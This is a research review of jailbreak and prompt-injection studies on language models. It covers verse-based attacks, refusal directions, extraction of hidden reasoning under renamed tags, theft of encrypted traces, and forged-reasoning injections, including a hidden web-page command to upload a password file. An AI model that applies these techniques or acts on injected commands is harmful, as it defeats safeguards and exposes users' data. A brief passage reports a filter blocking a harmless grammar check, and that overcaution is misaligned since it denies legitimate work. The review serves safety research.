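### Verse

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested a method based on poems, which worked on about 12% of requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested verse on 25 models from nine companies. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful MLCommons prompts into poems, then sent each model the original and the poem once each. Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600.

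On average, the models' unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for prose requests to 43.1% for requests in verse. DeepSeek's models went from 9.9% to 72.0% and Google's from 8.9% to 65.8%, while OpenAI's rose only from 1.8% to 8.7% and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to poems than to prose, so "universal" in the paper's title is too strong. The judges also counted an answer as unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if it would not have helped anyone carry out the request.

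Models with low attack success rates on machine-made verse could still be vulnerable to poems written by people. The researchers' 20 handwritten poems had an average success rate of 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nine, Claude Opus 4.1 seven and GPT-5 two. The requests in these poems were not the same as those in the MLCommons prompts, which may explain part of the difference in success rates. Within some families, the smaller models refused more often. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that these models may have failed to understand the requests in the poems, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to read Base64. However, GPT-5 and its smallest version differed by only two answers out of 20.

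Several members of the same group then investigated which features of a poem make it succeed as a jailbreak. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of prompts in prose and 46.9% in verse. They removed poetic devices from poems that had succeeded and added the same devices to prose that had failed. On average, changing one device reversed the outcome in only about 16% of cases. Adding rhyme turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven, a milder synonym had replaced an alarming word to fit the rhyme. Moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems did change the outcomes. They conclude that verse succeeds because irregularities accumulate and because it loses words that refusal training had taught the model to react to.

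They also examined the model's attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. A simple classifier given only attention patterns could tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time. It could predict whether the answer would be unsafe only about 66% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. Since the model clearly processes verse and prose differently, a failure to detect the form can't explain the unsafe answers. The signals that determine whether the model answers or refuses may lie outside attention, which this experiment did not examine. The experiment also ran Qwen3-14B without a reasoning trace.

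### Telling the two causes apart

If a jailbreak works through competing objectives, removing the part of the prompt that pushes against refusal should bring the refusal back, as it largely did in the 2023 controls. If it works through mismatched generalisation, the prompt has no such part, and its form matters instead. Models that can't read that form should be immune, as GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly was to Base64, and restoring the familiar wording should bring the refusal back.

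A jailbreak that extra training stops was not necessarily caused by a gap in safety training. Training on a few hundred examples stopped past-tense requests from working on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but targeted training also seems to have stopped role play on Claude v1.3, where the cause was competing objectives. Transfer between models is only a partial guide to the cause. Angell et al. (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, found that persona prompts that work on one model work on others far more often than enciphered prompts do. They attribute this to models representing natural language in similar ways, whereas a cipher depends on the quirks of one model. But past-tense requests are also natural language, and they worked on every model tested, so easy transfer does not point to competing objectives.

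Many real prompts combine the causes. A poem hides the alarming words and may also invite the model to join in creative writing. Franco's results suggest that framings that supply a reason or a role now matter more than fixed disguises. A single persuasive message, written by an attacking model for each request, succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. All the fixed transformations together succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The Fable 5.1 figure comes from a later round with a different attacking model, which may partly explain the rise from Fable 5.

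Developers have not necessarily solved mismatched generalisation. The fixed transformations had been public for years, so companies had ample opportunity to train against them, but an unpublished one could still succeed.

### Whether the model registers the harm

A model that answers a disguised request may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm and answered anyway. Researchers have looked for the difference in activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it processes a text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests and calculated

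r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

at each layer and at each of the few tokens that follow the user's request. From these candidates, they kept the one that controlled refusal best. Erasing this "refusal direction" from the activations made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

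The calculation doesn't establish what r represents. The model refused nearly all the harmful requests, so r could stand for harm, refusal, or a mixture of both. In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined the exceptions in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, looking at harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, their activations were close to those of other accepted requests. The model seems to represent harmfulness first and the tendency to refuse a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

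Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would separate their effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. They infer that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request.

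The second half of that inference is weaker than the first. "No" is a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction would make it more likely whether or not the judgement changed. A reader raised a related point about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* on the forum LessWrong, and the researchers agreed that the direction may act shallowly, by directly producing refusal words.

Zhao and colleagues found that, for some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal fell. A detector based on the harmfulness signal inside the open model Qwen2 classified 75% of persuasion prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained filter. In contrast, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) presents evidence that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the harm a model perceives in a prompt.

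Both findings can be right if different jailbreaks act on different signals. *HARC* (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals under three attacks. The DAN persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, as competing objectives would predict. Recasting requests as programming tasks suppressed both signals, as mismatched generalisation would predict, so the model internally represented the prompts as almost harmless. Prompts from PAIR, an automated method that rewrites a request after each refusal, fit neither account because they pushed the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal signal was active. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly once the model was writing its answer, too late to stop the answer.

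Treating each concept as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because a request is unclear, although adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work that identified families of directions able to control refusal. Outsiders also can't run such experiments on closed models, because the experiments require access to the activations.

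Andriushchenko and Flammarion could see only the summary of o1-preview's reasoning that OpenAI displays. In successful attacks, the summaries typically described the past-tense request as possibly harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about history. If the summaries are accurate, o1-preview detected the possible harm but gave it too little weight.

### Teaching the policy itself

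Ordinary refusal training gives a model examples of good and bad answers and leaves it to infer the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rule directly, starting with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but without any safety data. For each training prompt, developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's written policy into the system prompt, and the model writes a reasoning trace that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining traces and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge that can consult the policy.

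OpenAI reports that o1 generalises strongly to unfamiliar situations, resisting more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and making fewer false refusals. In its published example, o1 receives a request in ROT13, a cipher that GPT-4 had mostly failed to read. It decodes the request in its reasoning trace, identifies the attempted trick and refuses. Being able to read the cipher helped o1 refuse here, whereas Wei and colleagues had expected better reading to create new weaknesses.

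The past-tense results show the limit of that generalisation. OpenAI says it used the method on its o-series models, yet o1-preview still complied with 78% of past-tense requests, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. Its answers did tend to be less specific and less useful to an attacker. One plausible reason for the high rate is that a cipher looks suspicious and prompts the model to check the policy, while a question about the past looks like something the policy allows.

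The method also transfers imperfectly to smaller models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small open models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The small models learned to reason about policy but kept some unsafe habits. In many cases where a model gave one unsafe answer, most of its eight attempts at the same prompt were safe. In their internal activations, the unsafe answers also resembled what the model would have produced before training. Picking the answer that least resembled the old model's cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by 7.6% and 11.4%.

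### Training on recombined attacks

*Adversarial Déjà Vu*, presented at ICLR 2026, starts from the hypothesis that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of older techniques. The researchers extracted techniques from published attacks, reduced them to a smaller set of basic ones, and trained models on many combinations of these. The trained models resisted unseen attacks substantially better, including some multi-turn ones, and still rarely refused harmless requests. This training should help most against attacks that combine familiar techniques in new ways, and less against a technique with no close precedent, as rewording requests in the past tense arguably was in 2024.

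Framings can be combined in so many ways that it is difficult to cover them all in safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists individually can defeat it when combined. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* trains one model to discover new attack strategies and another to resist them. After one round, the attacking model succeeded 73% of the time against one specially hardened model, and 57% of the time when the researchers used its attacks on another.

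A defence may not need training examples of every form of attack if the model already registers harm in most of them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which of a model's attention components to adjust, and by how much. Trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training also included handwritten and automatically generated jailbreaks. It let through 98.5% of harmless requests in one test, but refused 10.3% in another designed to provoke false refusals.

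## Reasoning under another tag name

Most of the framings described so far disguise a harmful request, but a request for a model's reasoning under another tag name may not involve a harmful subject. In the simplest case, the retailer's system prompt tells the assistant not to write the usual reasoning tags. A customer with a broken kettle asks it to reason inside tags with another name before it answers, and it does. The reply then includes reasoning text when the operator wanted only an answer.

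Whether the assistant broke a rule depends on why the operator wrote it. A renamed tag does no harm if the operator only wanted to keep stray tags from confusing the software that displays replies, but it defeats the rule if the aim was to save the cost of reasoning or keep something confidential. When a system prompt lists only forbidden names, the model has to guess which aim the operator had. It can obey both the literal ban and the customer's request, so training it to rank the operator above the user helps little. The request also looks like a harmless formatting preference, which developers train models to respect.

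### Why reasoning can change places

In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) calls the place where reasoning goes "a learned convention". The trace is ordinary text that the model has learned to put between its reasoning tags. A program called a parser sends whatever is between the tags to a separate stream. Ronacher describes older models that, with reasoning switched off, wrote their thoughts into a command-line tool and had the tool discard them.

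Developers use different markers for a model's reasoning and sometimes change them. Mistral used plain-text tags in one version of its reasoning models, then switched in later versions to control tokens, symbols reserved for such signals. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a study of how further training can make a model lose its explicit reasoning, comes with software that recognises three styles of trace and lets users describe others.

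For any one model, the cues can be very specific. *Mid-Think* (2026) found that models attend to a few tokens in particular. An opening word such as "Okay" is associated with reasoning, and a blank line after an empty reasoning block with answering directly. These cues affect whether the model starts reasoning, but the ability to reason is in the weights either way.

Experiments on hybrid models, which can either reason first or answer directly, show that reasoning can appear outside its usual block. When reasoning is switched off, the software gives the model an empty reasoning block that is already closed. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models in this mode and used another model to judge their output. The judge found reasoning in the visible answer in 92% to 100% of cases. Some of this is to be expected, because the paper's printed example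 includes a request for step-by-step reasoning.

Their comparison of two models trained from the same base is better evidence. One learned only to answer directly, while the other, a hybrid, learned both to answer directly and to reason first. With reasoning switched off, the hybrid's answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the other model. The hybrid's answers contained 64,622 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the other model's contained none. On a harder set, the difference in length was much smaller and only one such word appeared, so the spillover is uneven. Training on more direct answers reduced the spillover, as did teaching the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. *Path-Lock Expert* (April 2026) still found that the direct mode of released hybrids "behaves like a softened form of thinking".

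Reasoning can also return when nobody trains for it. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B further with reasoning switched off, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. When the researchers then tripled the change that training had made to the weights, the model wrote the marker that closes a reasoning trace in 51% of its answers, although it had never opened one. The original model never wrote the marker in 1,260 such answers.

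Tripling the change takes the model far outside anything it was trained for, so that result is only suggestive. It is supported by a second test, in which Zhu and colleagues took the small part of the trained model's activations that separates the two modes and replaced it with the original model's values. About 75% of the gain disappeared, so most of it came from the old reasoning mode returning without its tags rather than from a new skill.

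When a user names a new tag, the model therefore only has to write a familiar kind of text under a different label.

### Names, purposes, tokens and parsers

An operator who wants to keep reasoning out of view can write a rule or rely on software.

| Control | Where it acts | What it can enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named tags | System prompt | Nothing with certainty, though a model may well avoid the listed names | Reasoning under any other name, or under none |
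| Ban stated by purpose | System prompt | Nothing with certainty, but it applies to every name | Whatever the model does not judge to be reasoning |
| Blocked token | Software that picks each token | That exact token never appears | The same reasoning without the token, or with a marker spelled out in ordinary characters |
| Parser that hides a channel | Software that delivers the reply | Text between recognised markers never reaches the user | Text under unrecognised markers, or a copy in the answer |

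Renaming the tag doesn't get around a rule that describes what the text is for instead of naming a tag. The retailer could tell the model to give only the decision and the part of the refund policy that supports it, and reasoning under any tag would then clearly break the rule. The model still has to distinguish an explanation from reasoning. If it is too strict, a customer whose refund it refused won't learn why.

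Blocking a token takes that judgement away from the model. Ronacher guesses that some services block the opening marker when a customer switches reasoning off. The model then cannot produce that marker at all, but the block doesn't cover any other symbol.

Software that looks for a tag by name can miss the same tag spelled differently. In *Claude can't tell you what it's thinking* (2024), a user describes extracting the system prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The output stalled whenever it reached the name of one reasoning tag, but the same passage came through when the user had the model respell the tag. The user first suspected a guard on the prompt, then concluded that software was watching for the tag so that it could hide the model's notes. This explanation is one person's reconstruction from outside and may be wrong, but the stall depended on the exact spelling.

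Parsers have the same limit. Open WebUI is a program that provides a chat page for AI models. Its *reasoning models* documentation lists six pairs of tags that the program looks for by default. The program moves the text between them into a collapsible box. An operator can add names to the list, but text under an unlisted name stays in the main answer. A parser also doesn't stop the model from reasoning. The documentation of Pydantic, a software library for building agents, describes a hosting service that includes the trace in the reply or leaves it out, depending on a setting.

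Such a setting is the better tool for an operator who only wants clean replies. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* advises developers who want to keep thinking text out of responses to change how the service displays it instead of switching reasoning off. The model can then still reason in its usual place, so it is less likely to do so in the answer. Conversely, Ronacher notes that giving a model a made-up tool to think in can draw out some of its reasoning, but only when its ordinary reasoning is off.

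### Instructions about the trace itself

Rules in a system prompt work only if the model follows them, and models follow instructions about their own traces poorly. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on simple instructions about language, length and format. The models followed these instructions 57.3% of the time when they applied to the answer, but only 15.6% of the time when they applied to the trace. No model ever wrote its trace entirely in capital letters or in a requested data format. Further training on examples raised one model's score only from 11% to 27%.

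*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with rules meant to protect people's privacy. The researchers gave models the personal details of invented users and told the models to reason only inside the reasoning tags, using placeholders there instead of personal data. Six of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in fewer than 1% of their traces. DeepSeek-R1 did so most often, in about 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the traces contained personal data.

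The placeholder figures somewhat overstate how often the models disobeyed, because a trace without personal details doesn't need a placeholder. This matters most for s1-32B, since only 19% of its traces contained personal data. The conclusion holds for the other models, which included personal data in about half or more of their traces.

The models also put some of their reasoning outside the tags without being asked. On average, 5.55% of their outputs had reasoning in the answer, and the worst model's rate was 26.4%. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly declined to give a user's age, then started reasoning again in the answer and stated it. In 24.7% of cases, a simple injected request for the reasoning trace recovered at least one personal detail that a similar request for the system prompt had not.

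These results help explain why a renamed tag can work even against a rule stated by purpose. An operator who governs the trace with a sentence in the system prompt relies on an instruction about reasoning, which models follow far less often than instructions about the visible answer, such as the user's request. Both studies tested only open models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) treats the privacy leaks as a symptom of poor instruction following and trains models to follow all kinds of instructions within their traces, such as a request to reason in the voice of Albert Einstein.

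### How well the bare request is documented

No one appears to have published a controlled test in which a system prompt bans the usual reasoning tags and a user simply asks for the reasoning under another tag name, so it is unknown how often current models comply. A good test would ask several models the same questions with and without the ban, compare requests that use a new tag name with ordinary requests to explain the answer, and record the hidden trace for comparison.

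The available evidence is anecdotal. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro copied its hidden reasoning into a separately named field of a structured reply. The developer had put the request in the system instructions, so no user request conflicted with an operator's ban. The developer believed the text was the raw reasoning trace but could not check this because Google had stopped showing raw traces.

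### Reasoning Exposure Prompting

The closest controlled evidence comes from a June 2026 study of a more elaborate method, *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*. In it, Lu, Tsai and colleagues gave open models a system prompt that confined all reasoning to a single tagged block and allowed only the final answer after it. They then tried to get the models to put their reasoning outside the block.

Their method, Reasoning Exposure Prompting, places three worked examples before the question instead of asking for the hidden trace. Each example shows its reasoning openly as part of the reply. Another model wrote the examples, so they contain nothing secret. The researchers presented them in formats that programmers use for code and tool output. A model that continues the pattern will show its own reasoning in the same way.

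To find out what the visible text was worth, they compared three traces for each question:

- r₀, the internal trace the model writes when nobody is attacking it
- r₁, the internal trace it writes under the attack
- r₂, the reasoning the user sees under the attack

If r₂ resembles r₁, the model is exposing reasoning it produced on that occasion. If r₂ also resembles r₀, that reasoning is close to the model's normal reasoning. A user of a closed model sees only r₂, so they can't check either resemblance.

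The measure of resemblance, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form,

ROUGE-L = 2 × (length of the shared series) / (length of text 1 + length of text 2)

so identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0. It measures wording. A faithful paraphrase can score low, and two traces that solve a problem differently will still share many common words.

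With Qwen3-14B on 500 questions, the overlap between r₁ and r₂ was 0.13 when the user only asked the model to repeat its reasoning after the block. It rose to 0.48 with the three examples in the most effective code-like format. On full traces, it rose from 0.14 to 0.62. The examples alone had very little effect, since the overlap was only 0.16 when the researchers presented them as plain text.

The plain examples are a useful control because they differ only in format. Lu and colleagues suggest that models learn to withhold their reasoning mainly in conversation, while pretraining on code teaches them to complete code-like patterns faithfully. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation, but they did not test the explanation directly.

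Length probably accounts for part of the rise. The plain request produced about 320 tokens of visible reasoning on average, and the attack about 1,115. For an internal trace of 2,000 tokens, a word-for-word extract of 320 tokens could score at most 0.28, while one of 1,115 tokens could reach 0.72. The attack certainly extracted more of the trace, but the scores don't show that each sentence was correspondingly more accurate.

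Results varied widely between models:

| Model | Overlap of visible text with normal trace (r₀, r₂) | Overlap of visible text with trace under attack (r₁, r₂) | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.36 | 0.62 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.32 | 0.62 | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.29 | 0.64 | 24.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.22 | 0.26 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.16 | 0.62 | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.09 | 0.19 | 39.4% |

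Qwen3.6-27B seems to have reasoned differently under the attack and then revealed much of that reasoning in its visible text. The text overlapped with its trace under attack as much as the most exposed models' text did with theirs. Lu and colleagues call the model "essentially immune" because the text had little in common with its normal trace. Only the largest Qwen model scored low on both measures of overlap.

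The attack also changed the models' behavior. On Qwen3-14B, the share of matching answers, used to check whether the model still behaved as usual, fell from 38.6% under the plain request to 33.8% under the attack. The overlap between its two internal traces fell from 0.38 to 0.26. About a fifth of its replies under the attack lacked the expected structure.

Even so, the exposed text was useful for training. A smaller model trained on the exposed traces that ended in correct answers improved from 71.0% to 75.8% on one mathematics test and from 2.2% to 13.3% on a harder one. When trained on answers alone, it fell to 25.5% on the first test. On a third mathematics test, it gained far less from the exposed traces than from the real internal ones.

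Lu and colleagues tested only open models because the major providers' terms forbid this kind of extraction and only an open model lets researchers record r₀ and r₁. In their experiment, only a paragraph in the system prompt protected the trace. Companies also train their closed models not to disclose reasoning and run filters around them, so the overlap scores cannot be carried over to those models.

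### Why a substitute may not match the hidden trace

The weak result of the plain request is probably the best evidence of how well a renamed tag works on its own. A model told to show its reasoning writes new text. It can draw on the hidden trace but doesn't have to copy it. It may shorten the trace, tidy it, or produce a plausible account of how someone would reach the answer. If ordinary reasoning was off, there is no hidden trace, and the text in the substitute tag is the reasoning the model did.

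Users tend to assume the opposite because the text has the hesitations and corrections of a real trace, but any model that has learned to write traces can produce those under any heading. Even a perfect copy of the trace would be an incomplete record of why the model answered as it did. Lu and colleagues cite earlier findings that reasoning models often don't mention hints that influenced their answers.

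### Why providers hide reasoning

Visible reasoning was a selling point when Anthropic introduced the feature in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), and users saw the raw text. For the later Claude 4 models, the service returned summaries instead. AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026), a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, gives "preventing misuse" as a reason.

The misuse that most concerns providers is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can also use the technique to copy abilities that cost far more to develop. Reasoning is especially valuable for this because it shows each step towards an answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude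 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reports that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out.

DeepSeek's method shows that substitute reasoning can be useful as training data even when it doesn't match the hidden trace. The reasoning has to lead to good answers, but it doesn't have to be the reasoning Claude actually used. A provider that guards only the original trace will therefore miss part of what it wants to protect. Anthropic says it has built classifiers to detect requests for reasoning that could be used as training data. It also looks for volume and repetition, because a prompt that may be harmless on its own is not harmless when coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

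Sensitive content is the other main reason to hide traces. Green and colleagues found that models repeat personal data in their traces. In tests of agents that combine information from several tools, *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found cases where the trace contained a sensitive conclusion that the final answer left out. A model can also work through dangerous details before deciding not to give them, and an output filter that checks only the answer will miss them. Developers could train models to write cleaner traces, but those traces may no longer show a monitor what the model is doing.

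None of this applies to most users of most assistants. Open models routinely show their reasoning, and seeing the steps of a calculation helps a student who asks for them. In the retailer's case, reasoning under a new tag is harmless if the context contains only a public refund policy and the customer's own order, but harmful if it also includes a confidential threshold for suspected fraud or another customer's details. The retailer can protect such material better by keeping it out of the context than by making any rule about tags.

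### Encrypted traces

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send traces to the customer's software in encrypted form, so the user can't read them. The software returns them with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. This saves the providers from storing the traces.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., August 2026) reported recovering the contents of reasoning traces from all three companies without breaking the encryption. The providers had not tied a trace to the account or conversation it came from, and most traces also worked with other models from the same company. An attacker could therefore give a stronger model's trace to a weaker model with less training against disclosure and have it write the trace out. Among the Claude models tested, only Fable 5 produced traces that the others could not use.

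The researchers had no original text to compare with the recovered traces, so on 120 programming problems they compared the length of each trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. The two agreed closely for most problems, which rules out short summaries but doesn't show that every word is right. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, could compare texts exactly, but only on open models with simulated protection.

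The contents of the recovered text were stronger evidence that it was real. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including the encrypted traces. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions and recovered 315,320 traces from them. An automated judge found at least one sensitive item in 328 sessions, or 4.9%. The items from real users' sessions included 62 keys to online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Of 704 items found in those sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Users often caused the leak by asking an agent to remove secrets from a project before publication, which led the model to list those secrets in its trace.

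An attacker could also use the hidden text in other ways. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer about preventing car theft, but its trace described weaknesses that thieves exploit. The researchers also showed that an attacker could forge reasoning by using a trace from one session to carry instructions into another.

Panfilov and colleagues told the model providers before publishing. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working. The researchers propose keeping traces on the provider's side and giving customers only a reference number. Attackers would then have no trace to work with, but the provider would need much more storage. Alternatively, a provider could bind each encrypted trace to one user and one conversation, so it would be useless anywhere else.

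Anthropic uses the binding approach. According to *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic article for customers, the company's service checks that a trace comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the service drop the trace and continue. The article says that people could previously get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that preceded a trace.

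The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation abuse among new accounts. On four models, including Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a trace, or a linked account, can have it read. That should protect people who publish their logs without realising what the encrypted parts contain. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers says a trace is also tied to a model.

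Honest developers are affected too, because many agents shorten old messages to save space or change their tools partway through a task, and both count as edits. Anthropic offers replacements for the common cases, but developers have to adapt their software to use them.

Binding protects the original trace but doesn't stop a user from asking for reasoning under another name in an unaltered conversation. A filter can judge that request by its purpose. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a separate refusal category for "reasoning extraction" and tells developers to change the prompt instead of retrying it on another model. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback*, an unofficial summary, defines the category as requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning and warns that harmless work can trigger it.

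Ronacher ran into a similar false refusal with another company's model. When he asked GPT-5.6 Terra to check the spelling and grammar of his post about reasoning traces, a safety filter blocked the request, and he had to use a different model.

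## How a model judges who is speaking

A renamed tag moves a model's own reasoning to an unexpected place. An attacker can also do the reverse by putting text that reads like the model's reasoning into a user message or a web page. The role tags still correctly mark that text as coming from the user or a tool, but Ye and colleagues found that many models act on it. They attribute this to role confusion, in which a model infers a text's role from how it sounds instead of from its tag. They explain ordinary prompt injection the same way, since a command hidden in a web page often reads like something a user would type.

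A model that obeys a command in a web page may have mistaken it for the user's, or it may have recognised the source and obeyed anyway. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the models' activations.

### Role probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for a probe that predicts the speaker's role, because writing style is correlated with the tags. Text in user tags tends to be questions, so the probe might only learn to detect questions.

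Ye and colleagues broke that link by giving every role the same text:

1. They took 250 passages of web text that did not come from conversations.
2. They placed a copy of each passage inside the model's own tags for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.
3. They ran the 1,250 copies through the model and recorded its activations at each token of the passages, leaving out the tags themselves.
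4. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict which tags surrounded a token.

A classifier of this type computes

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

where h is the token's activation, w_r and b_r are the numbers learned for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the score for the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace. Userness and toolness are the matching scores for user text and tool output.

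Since the copies of a passage differed only in their tags, the classifier had to learn the effect of the tags. The researchers also added random filler so that a token's position would not reveal its role. They accepted a classifier only if it could identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations it had never seen.

### Three versions of one conversation

The researchers then took a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, advised a beginner on growing tomatoes. They measured the CoTness of the model's reasoning text, first with the correct tags and then with the tags changed.

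| Tags on the conversation | Average CoTness of the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything tagged as user text | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's messages scored 3% and the model's answers 5%, so the probe could separate the roles. The score hardly changed when the tags were removed, though this should have left the probe with nothing to detect. Even when every tag marked the text as the user's, the reasoning scored only 2% for userness. Ye and colleagues conclude that a reasoning style and a reasoning tag produce the same signal inside the model, and that style has the stronger effect.

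Because one conversation with one model is weak evidence, the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models. This time they put users' messages inside tool tags, where injected commands appear when they reach an agent. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and toolness never exceeded 20%.

Position mattered more than style for system text. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began 100 tokens later scored about 5%. This might explain why the later parts of a long system prompt have less influence, though the researchers tested only one model.

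### Forged reasoning

To test whether the confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues had a second model write a passage in the target model's reasoning style, concluding that a harmful request was allowed. They sent the request and the passage together as a single user message. They used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set.

Plain requests and standard jailbreaks had attack success rates between 0% and 4% on all six OpenAI models in the main test. With forged reasoning, the rate rose above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the three sizes of GPT-5. Forged reasoning also worked on other companies' models, with rates of 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

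The researchers also tested agents by asking them to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. The command alone worked in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning beside the command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

A persuasive argument could have produced the same results, so the researchers varied the argument and the style separately. When they replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as a rule that depended on what the user was wearing, the success rate fell only from 63% to 60%. When they had a model rewrite each forgery in ordinary language while keeping its argument, the rate fell from 61% to 10%. The rewriting may have accidentally weakened some arguments, but that can hardly explain the larger drop, because the quality of the argument had made so little difference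 in the first test.

Those tests used models from late 2025. A later essay, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), reports that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning.

### Measured confusion and attack success

In gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% for CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions. When Ye and colleagues sorted all 626 attempts by CoTness, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Half the attempts were originals and half were rewrites, and the researchers already knew that the two halves differed in both style and success, so much of this rise may only reflect that difference.

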